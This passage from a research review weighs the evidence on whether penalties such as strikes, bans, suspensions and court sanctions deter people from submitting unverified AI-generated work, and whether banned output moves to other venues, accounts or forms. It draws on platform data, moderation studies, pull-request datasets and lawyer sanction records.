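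Under the new system, 44% of the violations that would previously have led to a suspension of three days or more led to a shorter one, according to Xbox (2024).

### Do people stop after one penalty?

All three companies present their reoffence figures as evidence that people learn from a first penalty.

| Company and date | People counted | Share with no further violation or penalty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
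| YouTube, 2019 | Those with a first strike | 94% | Not stated |
| YouTube, after the 2019 change | Those with a warning | More than 80% | Not stated |
| Meta, 2023 | Those with few strikes | Nearly 80% | 60 days |
| Xbox, 2022 | Those with a temporary suspension | About 67% | Not stated |
| Xbox, 2023–24 | Those with a strike | 88% | At most nine months |

Figures like these can arise even if nobody changes their behaviour. In the earlier example, people made 20 unchecked submissions, each with a 3% risk of a strike. About 46% got at least one strike and 12% got at least two, so about three-quarters of the people with a first strike never got a second. They all kept submitting unchecked work, but made too few submissions for a second strike to be likely.

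The companies can count only the violations they detect. A user who learns to avoid the filter, opens another account, or leaves the platform looks reformed in their figures.

Comparing the figures with each other is also unreliable. At YouTube, 6% of people got another strike after a first strike, while up to 20% violated the rules again after a warning. This may not mean that penalties work better than warnings, because YouTube may have detected more violations by the later date, and the first figure counts strikes while the second counts violations. At Xbox, by contrast, fewer players reoffended under the lighter system, but some of them had got their first strike shortly before Xbox did the count, which left little time to get another.

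### What happens after a platform removes a comment

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) estimates the effect of deleting Facebook comments without running an experiment. Facebook's software scores comments for how likely they are to threaten or incite violence. It hides comments that score above one threshold, and above a higher one it deletes them and warns the people who wrote them. Comments just either side of the higher threshold are almost equally bad, but Facebook is much more likely to delete those above it. The study therefore compares people whose comments scored just above that threshold with similar people whose comments scored just below it, using data on 412 million comments by American adults from the summer of 2022.

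First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion lowered this by about 0.12, or roughly half, partly because people wrote about a third fewer comments that week.

| Estimated effect of deletion | After 7 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| First offenders: later comments hidden or deleted | −0.12 | −0.19 |
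| First offenders: comments written | −4.6 | −2.0 (not significant) |
| Repeat offenders: later comments hidden or deleted | −0.11 | −0.28 |

Horta Ribeiro and Cheng's team concluded that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting in the long run. The totals are cumulative, though, so well over half of the four-week reduction among first offenders seems to have come in the first week. The later estimates are also based on fewer people and are less precise.

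Repeat offenders also lost the right to post for a day, which the follow-up period excluded. The penalties had a similar effect on them as a deletion and warning had on first offenders, though the margins of error were wide. The study therefore shows no clear sign that the suspension added anything, but it can't isolate the suspension's effect because the two groups are different people.

The study also supplies a baseline that the company figures lack. People just below the threshold averaged 0.23 further hidden or deleted comments that week, so at least 77% of them had none, although Facebook had mostly not deleted their first one. Meta's "nearly 80%" covers 60 days and a wider range of violations, but a large share of those people would presumably have stopped anyway.

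In threads with up to 20 comments, deleting a comment also reduced violations by other participants, probably because it stopped a quarrel from spreading. The effect was not general deterrence, because Facebook leaves no sign that a deleted comment existed. An unreviewed patch doesn't provoke other people to submit unreviewed patches the way a comment can provoke a quarrel, so software projects shouldn't expect this benefit.

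Human moderators seem to have a similar effect. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's opinions. Someone who has just lost their temper may calm down whether or not a moderator steps in. To allow for this, the researchers looked at people who kept commenting after posting a bad comment but before moderators removed it, and matched each of them with someone whose bad comment stayed up slightly longer.

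People's first comment after a removal broke the rules less often than their last comment before it, and the matched group showed no similar drop. The difference was statistically significant both in the same discussion (1,139 matched cases) and in other discussions (775 cases). The comparison covers only one comment before the removal and one after, and only people who stayed on the forum. People who had a comment removed were somewhat more likely than others to leave.

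A simpler before-and-after analysis in the same study made removal look much more beneficial. After a removal, people swore less, persuaded others more often and commented more frequently. The matched comparison didn't confirm that removal caused the changes in swearing and persuasion, and the researchers couldn't use it to test the change in commenting.

### Does an explanation help?

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have another removed later. Explanations from human moderators were not significantly more effective than those from bots. The study is observational, and moderators may mainly give explanations to people who seem likely to listen. Still, it lends some support to pasting a standard reply such as LLVM's when there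 is no time to write a personal one.

Bots may even have an advantage over human moderators. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Compliance was highest after removals by accounts that looked automated, and lowest after removals by human moderators or shared team accounts. The paper counts people as compliant if they neither post much less nor keep breaking the rules. Most people in every group had no further removals, so the difference mainly reflects how many kept posting. Bots may also handle more of the trivial cases, such as a missing tag in a title, which upset people less.

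The same study suggests that one standard message won't suit every case. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could increase it after serious ones. These details are tentative, because the study tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances and only 33 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Bystanders can also read a public explanation. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, compared people who had seen such explanations in two large Reddit forums with similar people who hadn't, and found that those who had seen them went on to post more. That is reassuring for a venue worried about scaring people away, but it doesn't show that explanations reduce violations.

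Some people who work in moderation want users to have a chance to correct a mistake before they receive a strike. One participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) suggested allowing about 24 hours. Other participants thought that uniform penalties were too harsh for well-meaning people and too lenient for persistent offenders. A preprint server or software project could adopt the 24-hour suggestion by letting people withdraw a submission, although a reviewer would already have spent time finding the fault.

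### Copyright warnings: a longer test

YouTube counts copyright strikes separately, and the first one requires the user to complete its Copyright School. Several countries have tried a similar approach, called "graduated response", on whole internet connections. Copyright owners monitor file-sharing networks and record the internet addresses of people who share their work. The subscriber then gets a series of warnings, followed by a penalty.

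France passed its law in 2009 and set up an agency, HADOPI, to run the scheme. It emailed its first warnings in October 2010. A second detection within six months led to another email and a registered letter, and a third within a year could lead to court. Judges could impose a fine of up to €1,500 and suspend the connection for up to a month, though the government abolished suspension for this offence in 2013. The offence was failing to secure the connection, so a parent could be liable for a teenager's downloads.

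The US Copyright Alert System, a private agreement between copyright owners and five large internet providers, began in 2013. Subscribers could get up to six alerts. The first were educational, the next required the subscriber to acknowledge them, and the last could bring a temporary penalty such as a slower connection. The system did not require providers to disconnect anyone. It ended in January 2017, and the film industry's trade association said it had not been equipped to deal with hard-core repeat infringers.

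Supporters pointed out that few people who got a first warning went on to get a second or third. YouTube, Meta and Xbox make the same argument, and it has the same flaws. For instance, someone who switched from file sharing to illegal streaming would no longer be counted. In *Evaluating Graduated Response* (2014), the legal scholar Rebecca Giblin reviewed the public evidence from seven jurisdictions and found little or nothing to show that these schemes reduced infringement.

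Two economic studies of the French law, both published in 2014, reached different conclusions. Danaher, Smith and colleagues compared sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with those in five other European countries. French sales rose by about 22.5% for songs and 25% for albums relative to the other countries, with larger increases in more heavily pirated genres. The rise began in 2009, when public debate made the law widely known but before HADOPI had sent any warnings. If the law caused the rise, it did so through publicity and the threat of a penalty.

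Arnold, Darmon and colleagues instead surveyed a large representative sample of French internet users. They found that the law had neither deterred people from piracy nor reduced how much pirates downloaded. Some of those who knew most about the monitoring had switched to channels that HADOPI did not watch. Neither study is conclusive, because sales can rise for reasons unrelated to piracy, and people may not answer honestly about illegal downloads.

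### Mass-produced AI content and loss of payment

YouTube and Meta often respond to mass-produced content by withholding money instead of giving strikes. In July 2025 YouTube clarified the rules of its Partner Program, which gives creators a share of advertising revenue. Channels that rely on mass-produced or repetitive videos, which YouTube calls "inauthentic content", can't earn from it. Creators may use AI if the result is original. In the same month Meta announced that it would temporarily bar Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work from its payment schemes and show all their posts to fewer people. Neither rule depends on whether AI made the content. Anyone who also breaks the rules on spam or deception can still get a strike.

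When people produce content for money, withholding payment has an advantage over a strike because it leaves them little reason to make more, whereas a strike matters only if the platform catches a violation. Curl removed the same kind of incentive when it stopped paying for vulnerability reports. But most open-source projects and preprint servers have no payment to withhold. Their contributors want credit or a line on a CV, or simply want to help.

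### How volunteer venues differ

Large platforms can check almost everything people post because software scores a Facebook comment in moments. This raises p, the chance of getting caught in the earlier formula. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, notes that even the best classifier makes thousands to millions of mistakes when a large network runs it on every account or action. Platforms can tolerate some of these errors because a first strike does the user so little harm. A software project can't automate its most important judgement, whether the author understood and tested the code, and detectors of AI text also make errors.

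Platforms also pay people to review the difficult cases. Xbox says that its safety team reviews a player's report before any penalty. In 2025 players sent 39 million reports, and 9.6% led to action, according to GamesBeat's *Xbox parsed 14.8B pieces of content, according to 2025 Transparency Report*. Even with software to sort the reports, that is far more than volunteers could handle. Filtering can also make a penalty unnecessary. Xbox (2026) credits a 90% drop in complaints about spam messages to blocking the messages before they reached players.

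A platform controls its own accounts, so it can make a penalty harder to escape. When YouTube restricts a channel, the owner may not use or create another one to get around the restriction, and can lose all their channels for doing so. Meta counts strikes on both Facebook and Instagram, although it restricts posting only on Facebook. A maintainer who bans someone from one project doesn't have this control over accounts. But even platforms that do have it can't stop people from creating fake accounts. Xbox took action against 7.3 million of them in one reporting period, down from 16.3 million in the one before, and says it now blocks many as soon as they appear.

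Large platforms also have enough cases to find out which penalties work. Wilson and colleagues built a system that predicts how each possible response, from a CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop bots) to a ban, would affect abuse and ordinary use, then chooses one. They tested it against hand-written rules for two weeks, on software that collects data from Instagram and Facebook without permission. The system reduced this abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no measured harm to ordinary users. They attribute the gap to differences in how mature the system and the rules were on each network. A project that bans two people a month would need years of records to compare even two penalties, unless it pooled records with other projects.

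## Do sanctions reduce unverified AI output?

No published study appears to show that penalties have reduced unverified AI output at any venue. The best evidence on whether penalties deter the people who receive them comes from Wikipedia editors blocked for other misconduct, more than a third of whom were blocked again within six months. Courts provide the longest record on whether penalties deter other people. Judges have punished lawyers for invented citations since 2023, and the number of cases has risen every year.

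### What blocked Wikipedia editors do next

*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors of English Wikipedia after their first temporary block. They had been blocked for personal attacks, harassment, edit warring (repeatedly undoing other people's changes) or disruptive editing. All had been active for at least a month and had written at least eight comments, so the sample leaves out most vandals, spammers and people who had barely started.

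| What the editor did after the first block | Share |
|---|---|
| Got another block within a week | 15.4% |
| Got another block within six months | 38.5% |
| Stopped commenting during the block | 10% |
| Stopped commenting within six months | 30% |
| Never got another block | 47.7% |

The groups overlap, since an editor can get a second block and then leave. The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure, 18%, for reoffending within six months, but this doesn't fit the other results. If 52.3% eventually got another block, half of them within 32 days, then about 26% reoffended in the first month or so.

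These figures, like those that YouTube, Meta and Xbox publish, don't include similar offenders who weren't punished, so they can't show what effect the blocks had.

The study is more useful for comparing blocks of different lengths. Editors blocked for more than a day reoffended about as often as those with shorter blocks, but more of them quit within a month (30% compared with 24%). Longer first blocks therefore seem to drive away contributors without making the rest more careful. However, administrators may give longer blocks for worse offences, which could hide a deterrent effect.

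Perceived fairness better predicted what people did next. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil studied messages that blocked editors wrote to administrators. Editors who apologised were less likely to reoffend than those who didn't, and editors who challenged the administrators with direct questions were more likely to. Explicit complaints of unfairness, with words such as "unjust" or "falsely", were also associated with reoffending, but that result was borderline and disappeared when the researchers compared editors of similar experience and activity.

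About 15% of blocked editors got their block shortened, typically by less than a day, and they were significantly more likely to stay out of trouble afterwards. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that a successful appeal convinces people that the system is fair. They doubt that these editors were simply innocent, because mistaken blocks are rare. But administrators grant most appeals to people who admit fault and promise to change, so administrators may just be good at picking the people who mean it.

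Editors who commented more per day were less likely to leave during a block but more likely to be blocked again, even after the researchers adjusted for their having more chances to offend. Established contributors lose very little from a one-day block compared with a permanent ban.

### How many bad pull requests could bans prevent?

A ban blocks only a person's later submissions, so it can't block much unverified output if most offenders submit it only once. Raskin and colleagues found 1,786 pull requests with a slop label or title, which came from 1,074 accounts. The median account had one such pull request, and the most prolific had 52.

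If all 76 affected repositories had shared a perfect ban that took effect as soon as an account opened its first flagged pull request, the 1,074 first offences would still have happened. The ban could have prevented the other 712 flagged pull requests, or 40% of the total.

If each repository had banned people separately, an account could have offended once in each. The average repository had flagged pull requests from 15.88 accounts, which makes about 1,207 first offences across the 76 repositories. Separate bans could have prevented at most 579 pull requests, or 32% of the total. A shared ban list would have shut people out of every project at once but stopped only another 133 pull requests, or 7%.

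The two projects with the most cases are transformers, a library for running AI models, and click, a Python tool for building command-line programs.

| Repositories | Flagged pull requests | First offences in that repository | Most that separate bans could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 454 | 298 | 156 (34%) |
| click | 291 | 256 | 35 (12%) |
| The other 74 | 1,041 | about 653 | about 388 (37%) |
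| All 76 | 1,786 | about 1,207 | about 579 (32%) |

Nearly every flagged pull request in the click project came from someone who had not been flagged there before, so even banning people after their first flagged pull request would have saved the maintainers very little work.

Real bans would do worse than these ceilings. The same person may open several more pull requests while maintainers review the first. Some people would return under new accounts. A rule that starts with a warning also lets through at least one more offence.

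However, the ceilings apply only to the flagged cases, and the true rate of repeat offending may be higher. Maintainers don't label every bad pull request, so an account with one flagged submission may have sent several others. Some projects had already blocked offenders, and the data can't include pull requests that those blocks prevented. People also had little time to reoffend, because more than half of the flagged pull requests date from the last three months of the study.

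The same gaps make it hard to test Will McGugan's impression that a fairly small number of people send most of the slop. Someone who sent one pull request to each of 100 projects would probably appear in this dataset once or not at all, because only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged cases.

### Flagged pull requests while policies spread

At least 60% of the flagged pull requests were an account's first recorded offence. Bans could have prevented these only through general deterrence.

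Maintainers flagged 62 pull requests opened in January 2026. The monthly number rose steeply to 342 in May, then stayed nearly level, at 327 in June and 335 in July. AI policies were spreading during the same year, and Hora and colleagues found that projects had already revised half of their dedicated policy files, in some cases to tighten quality controls. These data don't show that the policies stopped the rise, or that they failed.

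The total number of pull requests may have kept growing, as it did in 2025 in the repositories that Afroz and colleagues studied. If so, a flat number of flagged cases would be a falling share of submissions, which would be consistent with successful deterrence.

But maintainers may also have become less thorough about labelling. Tired maintainers might well close a pull request without labelling it. If they labelled 30% of bad pull requests in May and 25% in July, about 330 labels in each month would mean that bad pull requests rose by a fifth, from 1,100 to 1,320. Submitters may also have learned to remove the signs that gave them away.

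The set of projects changed as well. Fourteen repositories had their first flagged pull request in May, six in June and four in July, so the total could have stayed flat even if flagged pull requests fell in the projects that had been labelling for longer. In June, GitHub also began letting projects limit how many pull requests an outside contributor may have open at once. Neither study reports how many of the 76 repositories threatened bans, or when the threats began. Without those dates, nobody can compare submissions before and after a threat.

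### Fabricated references and arXiv's rule

No published study seems to have measured fabricated references from after May 2026, when arXiv announced its one-year suspension. The two large audits described earlier stop in August 2025 and February 2026. Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined computing-education papers published up to 1 April 2026. They checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the larger audits' finding that the problem was still growing shortly before arXiv acted.

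That makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. If the growth continued, arXiv could have more invented references a year later even though the rule had prevented many. If models improved, the number could fall even without the rule. The economist Jim Miller told Grove that hallucinated references would disappear within a few years, or even months. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites some evidence against this, a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently decline.

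A better test would compare arXiv with preprint servers that kept their rules unchanged. It would also need to include the papers that arXiv's moderators rejected, because stricter moderation reduces unverified AI output in the posted papers even if authors are as careless as before. The period that researchers can use is short because arXiv began limiting how often anyone may submit in October 2026, which could change how many papers are submitted and by whom.

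### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have been punishing people for submitting unverified AI output for much longer. In June 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers should be easier to deter than most contributors to open-source projects, because they sign under their real names, need a licence to work, and face an opponent with a strong motive to find faults in their filings.

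The case was also famous, and Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that the story would keep other lawyers from making similar mistakes. By late May 2025, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in France, had 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month. By 10 October 2026, it had 2,184. Vaquill, which sells legal data, downloaded the list and counted the American cases that involved a lawyer.

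| Year | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

At this pace, 2026 would end with about 465 cases, more than twice as many as 2025. Penalties haven't stopped the growth, but they may have slowed it. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI. If that number had grown tenfold while cases doubled, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by four-fifths. The count is also incomplete, because it includes a fake citation only if a judge mentions the problem in a decision and Charlotin finds that decision. He told Bloomberg Law, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, that keeping up was starting to feel like "a bit too much".

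Some judges have concluded that light penalties don't work. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes courts that imposed harsher sanctions for this reason, and cites a decision from February 2025. Judge Manasco, quoted in Law360's *Courts 'Turning Up The Heat' On AI Fake Citation Sanctions*, called the usual sanctions "insufficient deterrents" and ordered lawyers to publish the sanctions order in their other pending cases. Publication makes the penalty much worse for anyone who depends on their reputation. But judges see only the lawyers whom earlier penalties failed to deter, not those who started checking citations after reading about a fine.

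The heaviest penalties have grown considerably since 2023:

- An Oregon case led to $110,204 in penalties and fees, in orders from December 2025 and March 2026.
- In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.
- In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a lawyer indefinitely, though invented cases were only part of the misconduct.

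Most lawyers in the database received lighter penalties. Vaquill found a sum of money in 158 of the 587 American lawyer cases, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, $3,000 equals 10 hours of work. Spending an hour checking citations is then worthwhile only if the risk of that penalty is above 10% per filing. A six-month suspension takes away about 1,000 hours of work, so the risk would only need to be above 0.1%.

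Even lawyers who get caught are not always penalized. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted a sanction. Some penalties also go unpaid. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Ohio lawyer owed $7,500 for the invented cases and had agreed to pay $250 a month, but had paid nothing by the disciplinary hearing.

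Paying the people who find the fault may reduce unverified AI output more than a larger fine would. Bloomberg Law reports that the biggest awards come when opposing lawyers ask the court to reimburse the time they spent contesting an AI-tainted filing. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. Such reimbursement raises both the penalty and the chance of getting caught. A volunteer who finds an invented reference in a preprint, however, earns nothing.

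### Lawyers who did it again

At least one lawyer fined for fake citations has skipped citation checks again, though Bryan Garner, an authority on legal writing, thinks this is unlikely after such a penalty. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) describes the case. The lawyer's first fine was $2,500. After the second offence, the lawyer asked for a "modest deterrent penalty" of $950, having already paid more than $73,500 in sanctions of all kinds. The judge doubled the original fine, ordered further training and threatened to refer the lawyer to the disciplinary board after a third offence.

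Other cases are weaker evidence about the effect of punishment. Conventus Law reports that a Florida lawyer used hallucinated citations in eight matters, but a lawyer can make several such filings before the first sanction. Above the Law (2026) describes a large firm that adopted a cite-checking policy after an embarrassing incident and was then accused of filing invented citations again. The accusation was an opponent's allegation, and a firm can employ hundreds of lawyers who had nothing to do with the first case.

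A few repeat offenders among hundreds of lawyers wouldn't prove Garner wrong about the rest. Matching the names in Charlotin's list could show how many lawyers appear twice and how many of them offended again after a penalty. That count would still miss invented citations that nobody noticed.

Many lawyers may also believe that switching to a tool built for legal research solves the problem. Larger fines won't deter someone who thinks the tool has already checked its output. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. Even at 17%, a lawyer who asks five independent questions has a 61% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer.

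People who represent themselves in court are even harder to deter. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases, have no licence to lose, and may never file another lawsuit. *Who Checks the Citations?* notes that many don't know AI can invent cases and have no access to the databases they would need to check. First-time contributors who have never read a project's AI policy are in a similar position.

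### A study that could settle it

Projects that adopt bans at different times would provide a much better test. Researchers could compare the change in each project after its ban begins with the change over the same months in projects that have no ban yet. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses this method, a staggered difference-in-differences design, to study developers who began using AI at different times.

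Suppose unverified work falls from 10% to 6% of pull requests in projects that adopt a ban, and from 10% to 8% in projects that don't. The share fell by 4 percentage points in the first group, but it would probably have fallen by 2 points without the ban, so the estimated effect of the ban is a 2-point reduction.

Comparing projects with and without bans works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Projects may well introduce bans after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably be better even without a ban. The best solution is to randomize when bans start. If 60 projects want a ban, 30 chosen at random could start immediately and the other 30 six months later.

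The researchers would need to judge a random sample of pull requests themselves, without knowing which projects had started their bans. Counting labels would again measure maintainers' willingness to complain as well as carelessness. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in careless pull requests from 10% to 7.5%, they would need about 2,000 pull requests in each group, and more if those within a project resemble each other. Judging 4,000 pull requests at half an hour each would take 2,000 hours, or about a year for one person.

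Researchers could study new contributors to see whether the threat of sanctions deters people. To test whether being sanctioned deters people from reoffending (specific deterrence), they would need a second lottery that gives some first offenders a warning and others a month's ban. Following both groups across GitHub would also show whether banned contributors took their work elsewhere. The ban would look more effective than it was if they moved to projects in the comparison group, and less effective if they became more careful everywhere.

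Courts might be an easier place to start, because many filings are public and software can look up every case they cite. Courts also have different rules. Demir reports that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI and that Texas has proposed making signers vouch for their citations, while the Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a certification rule. Researchers could sample filings from before and after each change and count the invented cases, including those that no judge or opponent noticed. They should also check whether the real cases support the claims they are cited for. Of the 2,203 court matters in Charlotin's list by late October 2026, 933 involved a real authority that did not support the lawyer's or litigant's point. Confirming only that a case exists would not catch that mistake.

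## Does penalised output move elsewhere?

Some penalised output probably moves elsewhere, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Someone who loses an account or has unchecked work rejected can try another venue, open a new account, submit through another person, switch to another kind of submission, or hide the signs that gave the work away. For AI output, the evidence consists of a few policies, some anecdotes and one set of pull requests. The careful measurements come from studies of hate forums and crime, where usually only part of the behaviour moved.

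### To another venue

In July 2026 members of Codeberg, a code host run by a German association, voted 358 to 144 to exclude "vibe-coded" projects, which are built mainly by prompting a model. The rule is narrower than the ban on AI-generated contributions that Raskin and colleagues describe. Codeberg says it is unlikely to apply to projects with an active community or a long history from before language models, or to maintainers who merely accepted some AI-written patches. Codeberg planned no mass deletion, but it told people with heavily AI-written projects that other places might suit them better.

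SourceHut (2026), another code host, went further five weeks later. From 10 September, its terms prohibit new projects from using AI to write code, tickets or emails. Existing projects may stay if they follow the rule from then on. The others must leave, though there is no fixed deadline. SourceHut suggests they run their own server, join someone else's or move to GitHub.

Both hosts therefore want some displacement. One of their complaints is about resource use. Codeberg writes that some projects with a single developer and virtually no users take up as much storage and testing capacity as its largest community projects. If such a project moves to a host that welcomes it, that problem is solved for Codeberg. But the move does not change whether anyone checked the code, and SourceHut's rule also excludes AI code that somebody checked line by line.

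There is little evidence of how many projects have left Codeberg. *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (Sudhanshu K, 2026) reports that Helium, a web browser, removed its mirrors (copies of its code) in August, but Codeberg had also banned cryptocurrency projects. Some projects written in the programming language Haskell were moving the other way, from GitHub to Codeberg, although the forum thread *Haskell on Codeberg* warns that the AI policy makes Codeberg unsuitable for others. The blog post *Codeberg Divides* predicts that moderate users will leave. Its author could not say what share of their own recent projects a model had written, so some owners may not know whether the policy applies to them.

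Counting the departures would be fairly easy. Git, which most of these projects use to record changes, computes an identifier for each change from its content and history. These identifiers normally stay the same when a project moves, so a researcher could use them to look for the project on other hosts.

No published study seems to have tracked whether papers that arXiv rejected, or authors it suspended, moved to other preprint servers or weaker journals. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 rejected manuscripts, so someone could search for those titles elsewhere. Counting every match would overstate displacement, because many authors send a preprint to a journal anyway and some post it on two servers. Researchers would have to compare the rejected papers with similar ones that arXiv accepted, and count only the difference as displacement.

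The evidence on pull requests is a little better. In Raskin and colleagues' data, at most 133 accounts, or 12%, had pull requests flagged in more than one repository. The true share may be much higher, since most repositories never flagged any.

Sending work to many projects isn't necessarily displacement either. A bot in the transformers project treats an unusually high number of forks in 24 hours as a warning sign. A fork is a copy of a repository, which outsiders usually make before they propose a change. If someone forks 30 projects in a day and the first one bans them, they were going to contact the other 29 anyway. To find displacement, a researcher would need to see people approach projects they would otherwise have left alone.

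Contributors whose pull requests are rejected could quickly move to another project. Half of the flagged pull requests that projects closed without merging were closed within about six and a half hours. Only 4% of authors protested against the label or the closure. The rest may have given up, learned something or moved on to another project, but the data don't show which.

### To a new account or another person

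Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers and bots sometimes judge a pull request by its author's profile, for example when a new account opens several in a short time. Some of these accounts belong to beginners and others may belong to people who were banned under another name, but outsiders can rarely tell them apart. New accounts are so easy to create that a ban gives most occasional contributors little reason to stop, though no study appears to have measured how many return under a new account.

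A suspended author can also leave their name off a paper and have a colleague submit it. arXiv holds everyone who signs a paper responsible for it, but that rule doesn't cover someone who wrote the text and didn't sign. A paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts or places on their author lists, can use different names each time. Some employers seem to tell their staff to earn credit at Drupal with worthless patches, and if one employee is banned, the employer can give the task to another.

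Criminologists recognise this problem from the drug trade, where another dealer may take over an arrested dealer's customers if people still want to buy drugs. Nobody seems to have counted the cases that involve AI output. A ban is likely to achieve least where someone other than the banned person profits from the work.

### To another form

A project that bans careless patches may start to receive careless bug reports, security reports or review comments instead. Afroz and colleagues found no sign of this in 2025, when the number of issues fell below their forecast, but few projects had penalties at the time.

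People whose patches get rejected can also publish their own version of the program. Codeberg argues, without giving figures, that as collaboration becomes harder and less rewarding, people more often generate single-use software instead of improving a shared project. If Codeberg is right, stricter review in one place adds to the load on hosts, which have to store these separate projects and run their automated tests even though no maintainer has to read them. Some of the projects that Codeberg no longer wants may be work that other projects would have rejected.

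### Into concealment

Suppose an author asks a chatbot for a literature review and gets 40 references, three of them invented. A checking tool finds the three. The author replaces them with real papers that have similar titles and submits the manuscript without reading it. Every reference now exists, but the manuscript is as unverified as before. It may even be more misleading, because it now cites three real papers for claims they don't make.

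The author has removed the proof that arXiv would need for a suspension, and the rest of the manuscript is the same.

Concealment also makes deterrence much harder. In the earlier example, a two-hour check was worthwhile once the expected loss from a strike exceeded two hours. If a ten-minute clean-up removes 90% of the risk, a proper check is worthwhile only when the expected loss from the remaining 10% exceeds the 1 hour and 50 minutes that the clean-up saves. The original expected loss therefore has to exceed about 18 hours. With a 3% risk of a strike before any clean-up, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing 611 hours, compared with 67 if clean-up were not an option, and a smaller penalty would mostly persuade people to clean up instead of checking.

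The clean-up has some value because readers no longer waste time looking for papers that don't exist. Some authors may also read the sources the tool flags and find other mistakes.

Codeberg reports that some people instruct their models to hide traces of AI use and avoid common patterns, but it doesn't estimate how many. In the data from Raskin and colleagues, submitters disclosed AI use at the outset in 14% of flagged pull requests, and only after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. Maintainers cited an explicit trace of AI, such as a model's signature on a change, in seven cases. In 117, they gave no reason except that the work looked AI-generated. Submitters may be removing the obvious traces, or maintainers may not bother to mention them. Only a comparison over time could show whether penalties have made concealment more common.

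SourceHut punishes concealing AI use more heavily than using AI. It will not run detection tools or search for covert use. It promises patience to people who are open about using AI, but will suspend the account of anyone it finds has lied. Honesty helps only up to a point, because a project that admits it will keep using AI still has to leave.

### What happened when Reddit closed forums

In 2015 Reddit closed a racist forum and r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking overweight people. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues matched each regular user of these forums with someone who posted in related forums and had a similar account age, comment score and number of posts.

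After the closure, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. For the racist forum, it was 19% compared with 16%. Those who stayed used far fewer hateful words. Measured on a list of words that the researchers selected by hand, the gap between them and their matches shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum. On a longer list produced by software, it shrank by 82% and 59%. Users of the closed forums at least doubled their activity in hundreds of other forums, but hate speech there did not rise significantly. Reddit closed some of the replacement forums, and the others died out within weeks.

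Part of this drop was automatic, because the users could no longer post in the forums where they had posted many of the hateful words. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, avoided this problem by leaving the closed forums out of their analysis. They studied June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums without suspending their users. The most active users wrote 10% more comments in the rest of Reddit than they otherwise would have, but users of the closed forums wrote about 20% fewer slurs there, even compared with other people in the same discussions.

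Neither study followed people who left for other sites. The BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech* (2017) reports that the 2017 study's researchers accepted that Reddit might have made its trolls "someone else's problem" and doubted that the internet as a whole had become less hateful.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities to new sites. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, each set up a website when Reddit acted against them. The researchers compared the 120 days before and after, allowing for existing trends. Daily posts fell by 55% in the r/The_Donald community and 73% in the r/Incels community. The r/The_Donald community also lost 65% of its daily active users.

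The people who remained posted more often on average, but this doesn't show that the ban energised them, because they had already been unusually active on Reddit. The researchers found 8,651 usernames from r/The_Donald on the new site, and the typical user among them posted about 43% less than before.

r/The_Donald did become nastier. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42% of its earlier level, while r/Incels showed no significant change. If the increase applied to all of r/The_Donald's posts, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about a third, because there were so many fewer posts. Members who went to some third site don't appear in these figures.

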